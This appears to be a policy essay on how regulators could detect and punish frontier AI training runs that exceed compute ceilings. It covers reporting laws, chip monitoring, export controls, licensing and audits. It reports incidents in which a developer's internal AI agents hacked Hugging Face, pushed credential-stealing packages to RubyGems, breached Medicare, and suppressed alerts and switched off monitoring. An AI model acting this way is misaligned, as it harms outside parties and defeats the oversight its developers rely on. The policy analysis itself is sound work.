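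Where a law does require reports, the developer usually decides what is worth reporting. In California, a report on a critical incident needs little detail. It must state when the incident happened, why it counts as critical and whether the model was in use inside the company, and give a "short and plain" account of events. LawAI, a legal research institute, writes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the California law does not authorise the state's emergency office to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report. Large developers also send the office quarterly summaries of their risk assessments for internal use. But they choose which assessments to carry out, so a company that examines itself less thoroughly has less to report. California's justice department has general powers to investigate, but LawAI considers them insufficient.

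European officials face a similar difficulty. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the European Commission's AI Office. According to LawAI, it did not report an incident in May in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported the Medicare breach. OpenAI may have had a reasonable legal argument for not reporting such incidents, since they fit the EU's definition of a serious incident badly and it is uncertain how the law applies to purely internal models, but the AI Office could hardly challenge that argument over an incident it had not heard about.

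Outside experts can help, but they depend on the access a developer gives them. OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the Hugging Face attack. They produced 91 pages, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That excluded the warnings in May and June and the week OpenAI took to work out that its own agents were responsible. For those periods, the public relies largely on OpenAI's own report, which was also the source for Axios' account of the missed warnings.

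LawAI notes that public data do not confirm whether the internal model mainly responsible for the attack was trained with more or less than 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's law, even though OpenAI had published a detailed technical report on what the model did. If the law had capped training compute at that level, an outsider could have read the whole report without learning whether the model was legal.

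The same uncertainty applies to voluntary commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on commitments they had made from 2023 onwards, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. For protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero meant that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence, so they could not distinguish a broken commitment from one kept without public documentation. The White House had created no mechanism for checking.

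Even with access rights, an authority would need staff who could use them. Deciding whether a set of logs describes eleven small models or one large one takes experience of training large models, and most people with that experience work for developers. An authority that cannot hire them has to ask the developer what its records mean. Any authority also needs enough staff to follow up on the information it receives.

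The Medicare case shows how long a warning can take to reach the right people even after a developer sends it. OpenAI's email reached an inbox for public security tips at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September. Services Australia's cybersecurity team found it during a daily check the following afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. According to Information Age, the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. Services Australia administers welfare and health payments and does not regulate AI, so a specialised authority might well do better. But it would still need someone to read the messages and a way to get them quickly to people who understood them.

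### Is a project this large hard to keep secret?

Many people who think about enforcement would object that frontier training is far too big to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* makes a good case for this. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city. Its transmission lines would be visible in publicly available satellite images, and its waste heat would give it a distinctive thermal signature. Even a classified government project would probably have bought its chips through channels that investigators could trace. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that employees throughout the supply chain could report an undeclared data centre.

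This makes a secret frontier-scale site risky, especially for a company with no lawful reason to own so many chips. It helps much less against a developer like the one in the example, whose data centre is publicly known. Satellites can find the building and suppliers can count the chips, but neither can show whether a particular run stopped at 9 × 10²⁴ operations or continued to 10²⁶.

The argument from size also weakens as training becomes more efficient. Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold each year. At that rate, a developer could match the forbidden model two years later with 10²⁴ FLOP. A hundred chips could do that in the same 116 days, using about 70 kilowatts. If the ceiling had fallen to keep pace, that run would also be illegal, but satellites would not detect it.

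Large projects also involve many people, and each additional person who knows about a breach might reveal it. This part of the objection is stronger because it applies to known sites as well as hidden ones. But it assumes that enough staff understand what they are working on and that at least one of them is willing to speak. In the imaginary project, the electricity supplier could confirm that the site had drawn about 210 megawatts all year, but this would not show whether the developer had broken the limit. An engineer with access to the job logs could find that out in an afternoon.

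## What can monitoring of chips and data centres detect?

If an authority cannot count on an engineer to hand over the job logs, it has to look for breaches itself, and most proposals for doing so start with the hardware. Compute monitoring means tracking AI chips, the data centres that house them and the computations they run, to find large or forbidden training runs.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives five reasons for monitoring computation rather than data or algorithms, which people can easily copy and keep almost anywhere. Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computation, and the chips and buildings are big enough to detect. Chips are also "excludable", meaning that governments can keep them away from particular people. Computation can be measured, so a law can set a numerical limit and an inspector can check it. Lastly, the supply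 of chips is concentrated. TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, so monitoring could begin with very few firms.

These reasons are strongest at the frontier. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) notes that the most powerful consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. A ceiling low enough to cover what somebody could do with a few hundred graphics cards would lose most of the advantages on the board's list.

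### How big is the signal?

The earlier examples assumed that a chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. Real chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 4 × 10¹⁴ is more realistic. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, such a chip performs about 3.46 × 10²¹ operations, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 29,000 chips. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling, the run would draw about 40 megawatts.

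| Size of run | Chips needed for 100 days | Power | Share of a site with 300,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 400 MW | 96% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 40 MW | 10% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 4 MW | 1% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.4 MW | 0.1% |

A breach is harder to detect physically when the compute ceiling is lower. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP uses about as much electricity as a few hundred American homes. A developer can weaken the signal further by training more slowly, since a 200-day run needs half as many chips as a 100-day run.

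If the ceiling fell at the rate of Epoch AI's best guess for efficiency gains, an authority that could detect 29,000 chips would need to detect 290 two years later. At the slowest published rate, it would need to detect about 11,000.

The most detailed survey of monitoring methods, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, covers only work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. A breach of a 10²⁵ ceiling is at the bottom of that range, and a breach of a 10²⁴ ceiling is below it. Baker and colleagues leave out smaller runs because policing them would require more precise instruments and more intrusion into ordinary computing. They also conclude that nobody is likely to be able to prevent a given amount of training indefinitely, as chips become more plentiful and algorithms improve, but monitoring would give people time to prepare for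 what the models can do.

### Finding the chips

A developer that wants to exceed a ceiling can use chips the authority does not know about, or misuse chips it does know about. It will presumably pick whichever is safer. If an authority had a 90% chance of finding a hidden data centre but only a 20% chance of noticing a forbidden run in a declared one, a sensible offender would use the declared one and face a 20% chance of detection, and spending money on better satellites would not change that.

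A chip register would record who owns each advanced chip and where it is, from the factory to the scrapyard. Inspectors could then check a random sample of chips instead of all of them. Suppose a developer with 300,000 registered chips has secretly moved 2,900 of them, enough for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, to another building. An inspector who asks to see 300 chips at random has about a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing. If the developer moved only 290, that chance would fall to about 25%, and the inspector would need to check about 3,100 chips to raise it back to 95%.

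The register doesn't record how chips are used, so a developer that leaves its chips in place passes every inspection. Somebody would also have to trace the chips that companies bought before the register began. American officials still seem to work largely from sales records. For example, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia how many of its chips had gone to one suspected smuggler.

Location checks automate part of an inspector's job. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a version in which a server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. The delay limits how far away the chip can be. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip of no more than 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can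 delay the reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows. Engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* in early December 2026 that congressional leaders had cleared it for the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The industry's trade association had called the requirements untested and possibly unworkable. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this, and Foster says they never put it in writing.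 The bill would also accept site inspections or sworn statements by companies, both of which are easier to get around than a signal from the chip.

Nvidia has begun its own checks. On 30 November it said it would require some overseas cloud companies to install Fleet Intelligence, software that reports which chips they have and where, and that it would visit customers' sites after delivery. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 processors. That is under 3% of the nearly four million data-centre processors that, by one estimate, Nvidia shipped in 2023 alone. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed what happens to a customer that fails a check.

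Both the bill and Nvidia's programme are about chips that leave the United States. They would not detect an American developer training a forbidden model at home on chips that are in their expected locations.

### Asking the cloud company

When a developer rents chips, the cloud company can see much more than a satellite can. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed rules modelled on those for banks. Cloud companies would verify the identity of customers who buy computation above a threshold, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. On the assumptions used here, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would appear in their billing records as about seven million chip-hours. The companies can also cut a customer off, whereas a government cannot easily recover a chip once it has been exported.

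The bill does not show whether a customer spent its seven million chip-hours on one model or on twenty. A developer could also split the work between cloud companies so that none of them sees the total, which is why Egan and Heim want the companies to cooperate. The UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions renting chips in another country as another way to avoid monitoring.

The largest gap concerns developers that own their data centres. Egan and Heim suggest only that these developers might keep similar records on themselves.

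The first American rules on remote access date from November 2026, when, according to Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese AI developers from renting restricted chips through overseas data centres. The rule requires somebody to check who the customer is. Enforcing a training ceiling would also require them to check how much computing the customer does.

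### Looking from outside and walking in

Satellites and power data can help find a big undeclared site, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* classes them as supplements because a determined developer could build underground, under water or inside a building disguised as something else. Hiding a site also carries risks for the developer. For instance, few contractors know how to build a data centre under water, and any of them might reveal the project.

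A developer could also spread the training over several places. Ten sites with 2,900 chips each could complete the 10²⁶ run in the same 100 days if the connections between them slowed it only slightly, and each site would draw only 4 megawatts. Harack and colleagues deliberately start from the pessimistic assumption that this will become practical.

Opinions differ more on inspections. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that on-site inspectors who could question staff and access company data could make an unapproved training run very hard to hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by contrast, treats inspections as a supplement to other verification methods.

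The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the survey's low ranking applies to searches for hidden sites, which inspectors can visit only after somebody has told them where to go. At a known site, inspectors with the job logs would have the best available evidence. The runway comparison overlooks that a controller can recognise a plane on sight, while an inspector walking between the racks can't tell a legal run from an illegal one. Inspection therefore depends almost entirely on access to the data and on whether the logs have been falsified. It needs no new technology, so a government could start as soon as it had the legal right and the staff.

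### Checking what a chip is running

If an authority does not trust the logs, it needs some independent way to test them. Engineers have proposed three.

The chip itself could record which code and data produced which model. A feature called secure boot makes a chip run only approved system software, and that software could sign a certificate containing the record. This would give the clearest view, and related security features already exist in leading chips. Harack and colleagues think those features could allow a quick start. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is more doubtful and predicts that people could hack the current versions. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official certification. Hardware flaws are also very hard to repair after manufacture, and replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

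Separate devices could instead record a sample of the data that passes between chips. They do not require trusting the chip, and engineers could add some versions to existing data centres. But the most thorough version requires redesigning the networking hardware next to the chips, and the recordings are useless if the traffic is encrypted and the developer keeps the key.

The third approach combines power sensors with repeat calculations. Suppose, as in the previous section, that a developer claims to have trained eleven legal models in a row but actually trained one illegal model. An inspector picks a random stretch of one claimed run and asks for the data, the code and the weights saved at the start of that stretch. The inspector then repeats the stretch on trusted chips and compares the result with the weights that the developer says came next. The developer would have to fake a long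 series of weights to pass such tests. Researchers have found ways to do this, and others have proposed further tests to catch the fakes.

The sensors are meant to stop a developer from declaring most of its models but leaving one out. They estimate how much work the chips did in total, and the inspector checks that the declared runs account for it. At a site with 300,000 chips, a 1% error in the estimate could conceal the work of 3,000 chips, which is enough to train a 10²⁵ FLOP model in under 100 days. Detecting a 10²⁴ FLOP run would require an estimate accurate to within about 0.1%. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that such sensors will be useful mainly where it does not matter if a fairly small fraction of the work goes undeclared.

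### How ready the methods are

Both of the large surveys from 2025 estimate how soon the methods could work.

| Method | Estimated readiness | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Could start with little preparation (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*) | How many people know, and how loyal they are to the employer |
| Devices outside the chip | Perhaps several months of focused work (Harack and colleagues) | Imprecise readings and unsolved problems in interpreting them |
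| New features inside the chip | Several years (Harack and colleagues) | Hackers, and the millions of chips already in use |
| A full system for checking rules on data-centre computation | Not available today, but achievable with five years of serious effort (Harack and colleagues) | Whether governments make the effort |

The experts whom the UN Scientific Advisory Board consulted agreed less about hardware checks between rival states. Some thought engineers could bring the checks to production in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while others thought this was impossible.

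Most of these estimates are for governments trying to detect each other's violations. An American authority supervising an American company has an easier job because it can order the company to provide access and punish it for refusing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that many of the same methods would work for domestic rules. Still, the estimates start from when a serious effort begins, so they don't imply that a system will be ready by 2030.

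The methods in the table that are closest to ready for use rely on people. A frontier AI project can have hundreds of possible informants or more. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for its Gemini models. These lists leave out many of the technicians and suppliers who might notice something. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that the number of possible informants may fall as AI systems take over more of the research, and that a violator could confine the work to a small, closely watched group.

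### What monitoring costs in secrecy

The methods that reveal the most about a breach also reveal the most about the company's other work. A register shows where a company's chips are, which is fairly harmless to disclose. The United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear bases were. Repeating part of a training run is riskier because the inspector needs the weights, data and code, which are the developer's most valuable secrets. An inspector might leak them, or thieves might steal them from the authority if its security is weaker than the company's.

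Engineers can reduce this loss of privacy. Harack and colleagues describe a neutral data centre, which both sides help to secure, that would run agreed tests on the developer's files and release only the results. Rival governments would probably need something like this, but a domestic authority may not, since bank supervisors already handle confidential records under a legal duty of secrecy. The cloud checks may intrude least on privacy for what they show, because the cloud company already knows how much computing each customer uses.

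Monitoring can also give too much power to whoever runs it. Sensors could contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage, and chips that block forbidden work would let an official shut down a lawful company. Infobae reports that Foster already plans to propose a law next year that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before it connected. Requiring several parties to approve any shutdown would lower the risk of abuse but also slow the response to a real breach.

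These drawbacks grow as the ceiling falls. Watching for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP affects a handful of very large companies, but watching for 290 chips would bring in many organisations that have no intention of building a frontier model. The authority would learn a good deal about their work and still have a rather poor chance of catching anyone.

### Export controls as a real test

American export controls on AI chips are the closest thing to a working system of compute monitoring. In some ways they are easier to enforce than a training ceiling, because enforcers need to establish only whether a chip is in China, not what it has been computing. In other ways they are harder, because the suspects are often shell companies in other countries.

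The record of detecting chip smuggling is mixed at best. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in three months. It also cites a researcher who puts the largest single shipments at about 10,000 chips, enough to complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in 29 days. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Prosecutions show that investigators can catch smugglers, but a great deal of hardware may have moved first. Nvidia maintains that the diversion authorities have found is insignificant compared with the computing power China already has.

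Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore and a large Nvidia customer, shows what can happen after the authorities become suspicious. The US Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 whether Megaspeed had broken export controls. According to the official timeline in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), the department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list the next month. Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted* (2026), a weaker source, adds that American agents and Singaporean police inspected the company that June and interviewed its chief executive.

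Commerce handed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that it did so after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the Commerce agents, while a Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Commerce did not add Megaspeed and six linked companies to its Entity List until 23 November 2026. Companies on the list need a licence for controlled American goods and will normally not get one. By then the case had become a political scandal, and the Treasury Secretary had publicly complained that Megaspeed was still not listed.

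Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed seventeen months before the government listed the company, although this meant losing a customer. A developer could fit five 100-day training runs into that time. Prosecutors may have had good reasons to wait. The government has not shown that Megaspeed diverted any chips, and the company says it complies with the law. *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes the two departments as promising to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", so they were still treating the offence as unproven. But listing a company requires less evidence than convicting it, and the department had had its suspicions, the seller's records and the power to act for well over a year.

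Specialists also disagree about how much effect the listing will have. Chris McGuire, a former export-control official, says it will have almost no effect on Megaspeed's ability to buy Nvidia chips, because they are made in Taiwan and Commerce left out the designation that extends a listing to foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, however, argues that a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, so the listing should still cut off the supply.

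The deterrence condition *p* × *f* > *g* assumed that proof always leads to the penalty. The Megaspeed case suggests that an authority can strongly suspect a violation and have a lawful sanction available, yet still take a long time to impose it. bdnews24's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department's handling of the case. Whatever they find, Commerce had added no company to the Entity List since October 2025, and it had held off on listing other Chinese firms that officials had considered, including the AI developer DeepSeek.

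## What do licences, audits and reporting duties add?

The Commerce Department had to build a case against Megaspeed before it could act, and the company stayed in business while officials decided. Under a licensing system, an authority has to approve an activity before it begins, so a slow decision delays the applicant instead of enforcement.

### What a licence changes

Suppose a law requires a licence for every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and the authority never approves one above 10²⁵. A developer planning a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP must first submit its plans, including the size of the model, the amount of data, the chips and the dates. If the plans are vague, the authority can refuse the licence. Without licensing, officials could not act on vague plans alone, and the run would go ahead.

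Licensing also makes proof easier, because an unlicensed run is itself a breach. In the earlier example, an outsider could not tell eleven legal runs from one forbidden run. If each of the eleven needs a licence and the developer has none, the authority only has to show that large training runs took place. The developer could still claim to have trained about a hundred models just below 10²⁴ FLOP, but officials could ask to see them.

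The authority can also withdraw a licence. For a developer whose business depends on training new models, a year without one may cost far more than a fine. In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale and be able to take the licence away.

### What the authority still cannot see

A developer that never applies for a licence does not appear in the licensing authority's files. The authority can find it only by the methods in the previous section, although a list of licensed sites would narrow the search.

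Violations by licence holders are harder to detect. A developer with eleven valid licences could use the chips, power and dates they cover for a single run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and anything a satellite or electricity meter picked up would be consistent with its paperwork. To catch it, an inspector would have to compare the saved weights and job logs with the plans. Licensing therefore raises the detection probability most for companies with no legitimate reason to train large models, and much less for the established developers that are best able to break the limit.

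Licensing also suits limits on computation better than limits on research. An applicant can state in advance how many operations a run will need, but not what a research project will discover, so a licence for research would depend heavily on the applicant's description of its own intentions.

### Who gains from licensing?

Critics expect licences to protect the companies that already have them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2023 that falling training costs would make licensing unworkable and that licensing would further concentrate the industry. If tests and lawyers for one application cost $20 million, the expense would be 0.05% of a year's turnover for a developer with $40 billion and 10% for a start-up with $200 million.

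How much this matters depends on where the threshold is. The 29,000 chips for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $870 million at $30,000 each, so a $20 million application adds little to an already very high cost of entry. The 290 chips for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP cost $8.7 million, so the application would cost more than twice as much as the hardware. If regulators lower a ceiling to keep up with more efficient training, the critics' objection gets stronger each year.

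To protect small companies, California and Illinois reserve the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That threshold makes sense for reporting duties but not for a hard limit, since a well-funded laboratory can train a forbidden model before it has sold anything. Anthropic's policy framework has a better test. It would also cover developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

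Regulators may also come to depend on the companies they license for staff and for explanations of the technology. The opposite danger is that an authority uses its power to punish companies for unrelated reasons. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its model Claude for domestic mass surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons, and the department removed the company from its supply chain. A LawAI analysis reports that one federal judge found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. But an appeals court upheld the exclusion under a different statute, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing.

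A licensing authority would have more power over a developer than a customer does, even one as large as the Pentagon. Supporters of licensing can reasonably answer that officials should have less discretion. An official who can refuse a licence only if a planned run exceeds a published limit would find it hard to use licensing to punish a critic.

### The laws on the books

None of the main laws on frontier developers is a licence in this sense.

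| Law | Main duties | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Start | Could it stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general enforces | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 | No. It punishes omissions and false statements |
| New York, RAISE Act | Register; publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general enforces | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 | No. It punishes omissions and false statements |
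| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly outside audit and a disclosure statement | Independent auditor, state emergency agency, attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for a missing statement | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Only on paper. It forbids development without a statement but enforces this with the daily fine |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks; report serious incidents | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Not directly. The Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market |

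Illinois comes closest to licensing. According to the National Law Review, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers the company's identity, ownership, Illinois premises and contacts, but not the model. A developer that ignored the rule throughout a 116-day training run would owe $116,000.

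The European fine is the only one in the table large enough to worry the hypothetical developer with $500 million to gain. However, LawAI cites some legal writers who think that although a model meant for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, enforcement has to wait until launch. A developer that kept the model internal might therefore never face enforcement.

The California and Illinois laws could enforce a ceiling indirectly. Both require large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, as Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53* explains for California. If a developer wrote a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP into its framework and then exceeded it, the state could fine it. But the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a voluntary ceiling would probably last only until the developer wanted to exceed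 it.

### What reporting duties miss

Reporting duties could help enforce a ceiling in much the same way as licences. If developers had to declare every training run above a certain size, an authority could punish an undeclared run without proving that it was dangerous. Present laws instead require reports mainly when something has gone wrong, and they define such incidents narrowly.

According to LawAI, three of the four kinds of critical incident in California's law require physical harm to have already occurred. If a foreign government stole a model's weights, the developer would have to report the theft only if it led to death or injury. The fourth kind is a model using deception to escape its developer's controls. This counts only if it shows a material increase in catastrophic risk, which a developer can rarely judge with confidence.

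California may change this. The governor has ordered state agencies to recommend amendments, and LawAI has proposed some. Under LawAI's proposals, developers would have to report observable events, such as an autonomous cyberattack or the theft of unreleased weights, even if nobody was hurt. They would also need reasonable ways to detect incidents, so that a company couldn't avoid the duty by not looking. The Office of Emergency Services could compel records and testimony, and developers would have to preserve evidence of an incident for five years.

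The last two proposals would be the most useful for enforcing a ceiling. A developer can't produce job logs it has lawfully deleted. To help enforce a ceiling, however, a preservation duty would have to begin with the run, since it may be much later before anyone suspects an incident.

LawAI also discusses protecting companies from sanctions when they report incidents, as aviation regulators do. That seems sensible for accidents, which developers may otherwise keep quiet. Extending the protection to deliberate breaches of a hard limit would be a mistake, because a developer could train the forbidden model, collect most of the benefit and then report itself to avoid the fine.

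### What can an auditor find?

In an audit, someone from outside the company examines its records. The audit's value depends on who pays the auditor, what the auditor may inspect and who receives the findings.

Developers normally pay for their own audits. Illinois requires them to hire auditors who have expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial conflicts, but the fee still gives auditors a reason to keep the client happy. Suppose an audit firm earns $5 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five years. If it would lose the contract by reporting a breach, reporting would cost it $25 million. If the government has a 20% chance of discovering that the firm hid the breach, the penalty has to exceed $125 million to make reporting the more profitable choice.

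Losing its licence to audit could cost a firm with several large clients that much. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, would have the government license competing verifiers. The government could revoke a licence if a verifier's work proved unreliable, according to Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI. Under a draft bill from Anthropic, auditors would instead register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI warns that such auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Fathom has an interest in the market it wants to create, but the auditors' incentives support its case for revocable licences.

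Two California bills, as introduced in 2025, also regulated the people who check AI developers. SB 813 had the attorney general approve private verification bodies and gave developers certified by those bodies a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 required AI auditors to enrol with the state. Neither text gave anyone the power to stop a training run.

The auditor's access matters at least as much as its independence. In Illinois the auditor assesses whether the developer substantially complies with the law and whether its internal controls work. Since the law contains no ceiling, the auditor has no particular reason to add up the operations in the job logs. An auditor who did so would still depend on the developer's systems having recorded everything. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mentions an October report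 by OpenAI that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

Audits can also come months after a breach. A 116-day run that began the day after a yearly audit would finish about eight months before the next one. An earlier draft of the federal bill, described in Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), proposed audits twice a year, which would shorten the wait to about two months. In both cases the model would already exist, so the audit couldn't prevent the breach, though it could still deter the developer if the logs survived and the penalty was large.

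Illinois does well at getting findings to the authorities. The developer must send a summary and a redacted report to the emergency agency and the attorney general within 30 days, and publish both documents. Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator that found an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. A training run that had only passed a numerical limit would not obviously trigger this duty.

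### Testing the White House accord

The law requires any security agreement that the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States negotiates with a company to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. A former committee official, writing in Homeland Security News Wire, suggests applying the same test to the White House accord, which includes a promise of outside audits.

The audit promise is not very effective, at least for enforcing a hard limit. The accord sets no ceiling, so the auditor can check only whether the company follows procedures it chose for itself. The audit might still uncover careless security, and doing so would have been useful at OpenAI last summer.

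The promise is partly verifiable. An outsider could confirm that a company had hired an auditor, but no official has the job of finding out what the auditor saw or whether the company acted on it. This also makes the promise hard to monitor over time. It is unenforceable because the wording is too noncommittal. The accord uses "will" only once, for a commitment to meet regularly and set standards.

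Illinois's audit rule passes more of the test. The duty is binding, and state officials receive the results and can impose a fine. Its weakness is effectiveness, since the maximum fine is $3 million, which a developer with $40 billion in annual turnover takes in about every forty minutes.

### The competing federal proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It would apply to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. It would require independent verification, risk plans and incident reports, and would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Fathom wants officials to be able to act earlier, before a catastrophe is imminent, but neither the bill's power nor Fathom's version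 would cap training.

The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could reach a floor vote in December. Since then the elections have changed the politics, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without him. She released an outline of a new version on 19 November, but the full text had not appeared by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Unless Congress passes the bill before it adjourns, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January.

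The most important change for hard limits concerns state law. The June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies train and build models, which would almost certainly have ruled out a state ceiling. The July bill barred only new state obligations on transparency, audits and incident reports. The November outline would keep state laws that protect the public more strongly than federal law does. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, objects that companies need one standard across fifty states. In Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Utah legislator Doug Fiefia replies that "Three years is a lifetime in AI".

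Anthropic's draft, which Politico published in October, is narrower. It would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

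That procedure would do little to stop a forbidden training run. An unfinished model usually hasn't had the tests that might show an imminent risk, so the department would have no evidence to show the judge. Under a ceiling on training compute, the department would only need to show how many operations the run had used.

The draft would also prohibit every other federal agency from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. Anthropic has a motive for wanting this. On 12 June the government used export controls to make the company suspend access to two of its most advanced models, and it lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Requiring a judge's approval would protect developers from arbitrary orders, which are a fair concern after the dispute with the Pentagon. But it would also take away the only power the government is known to have used to stop a frontier model quickly.

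Even people who want strong rules disagree about the draft. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said it made him "viscerally angry". Bullock called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws. The News International reports that Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted another bill on catastrophic risks.

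### Has anyone paid a penalty?

No authority appears to have fined a frontier developer under any of the laws in the table, partly because the laws are so new. New York's and Illinois's have not taken effect, and the European Commission gained the power to impose fines only in August.

California's law has been in force for nearly a year, but outside groups can't sue under it. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that only the attorney general can seek penalties, while employees can sue over retaliation. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disputed the accusation, and no public penalty seems to have followed.

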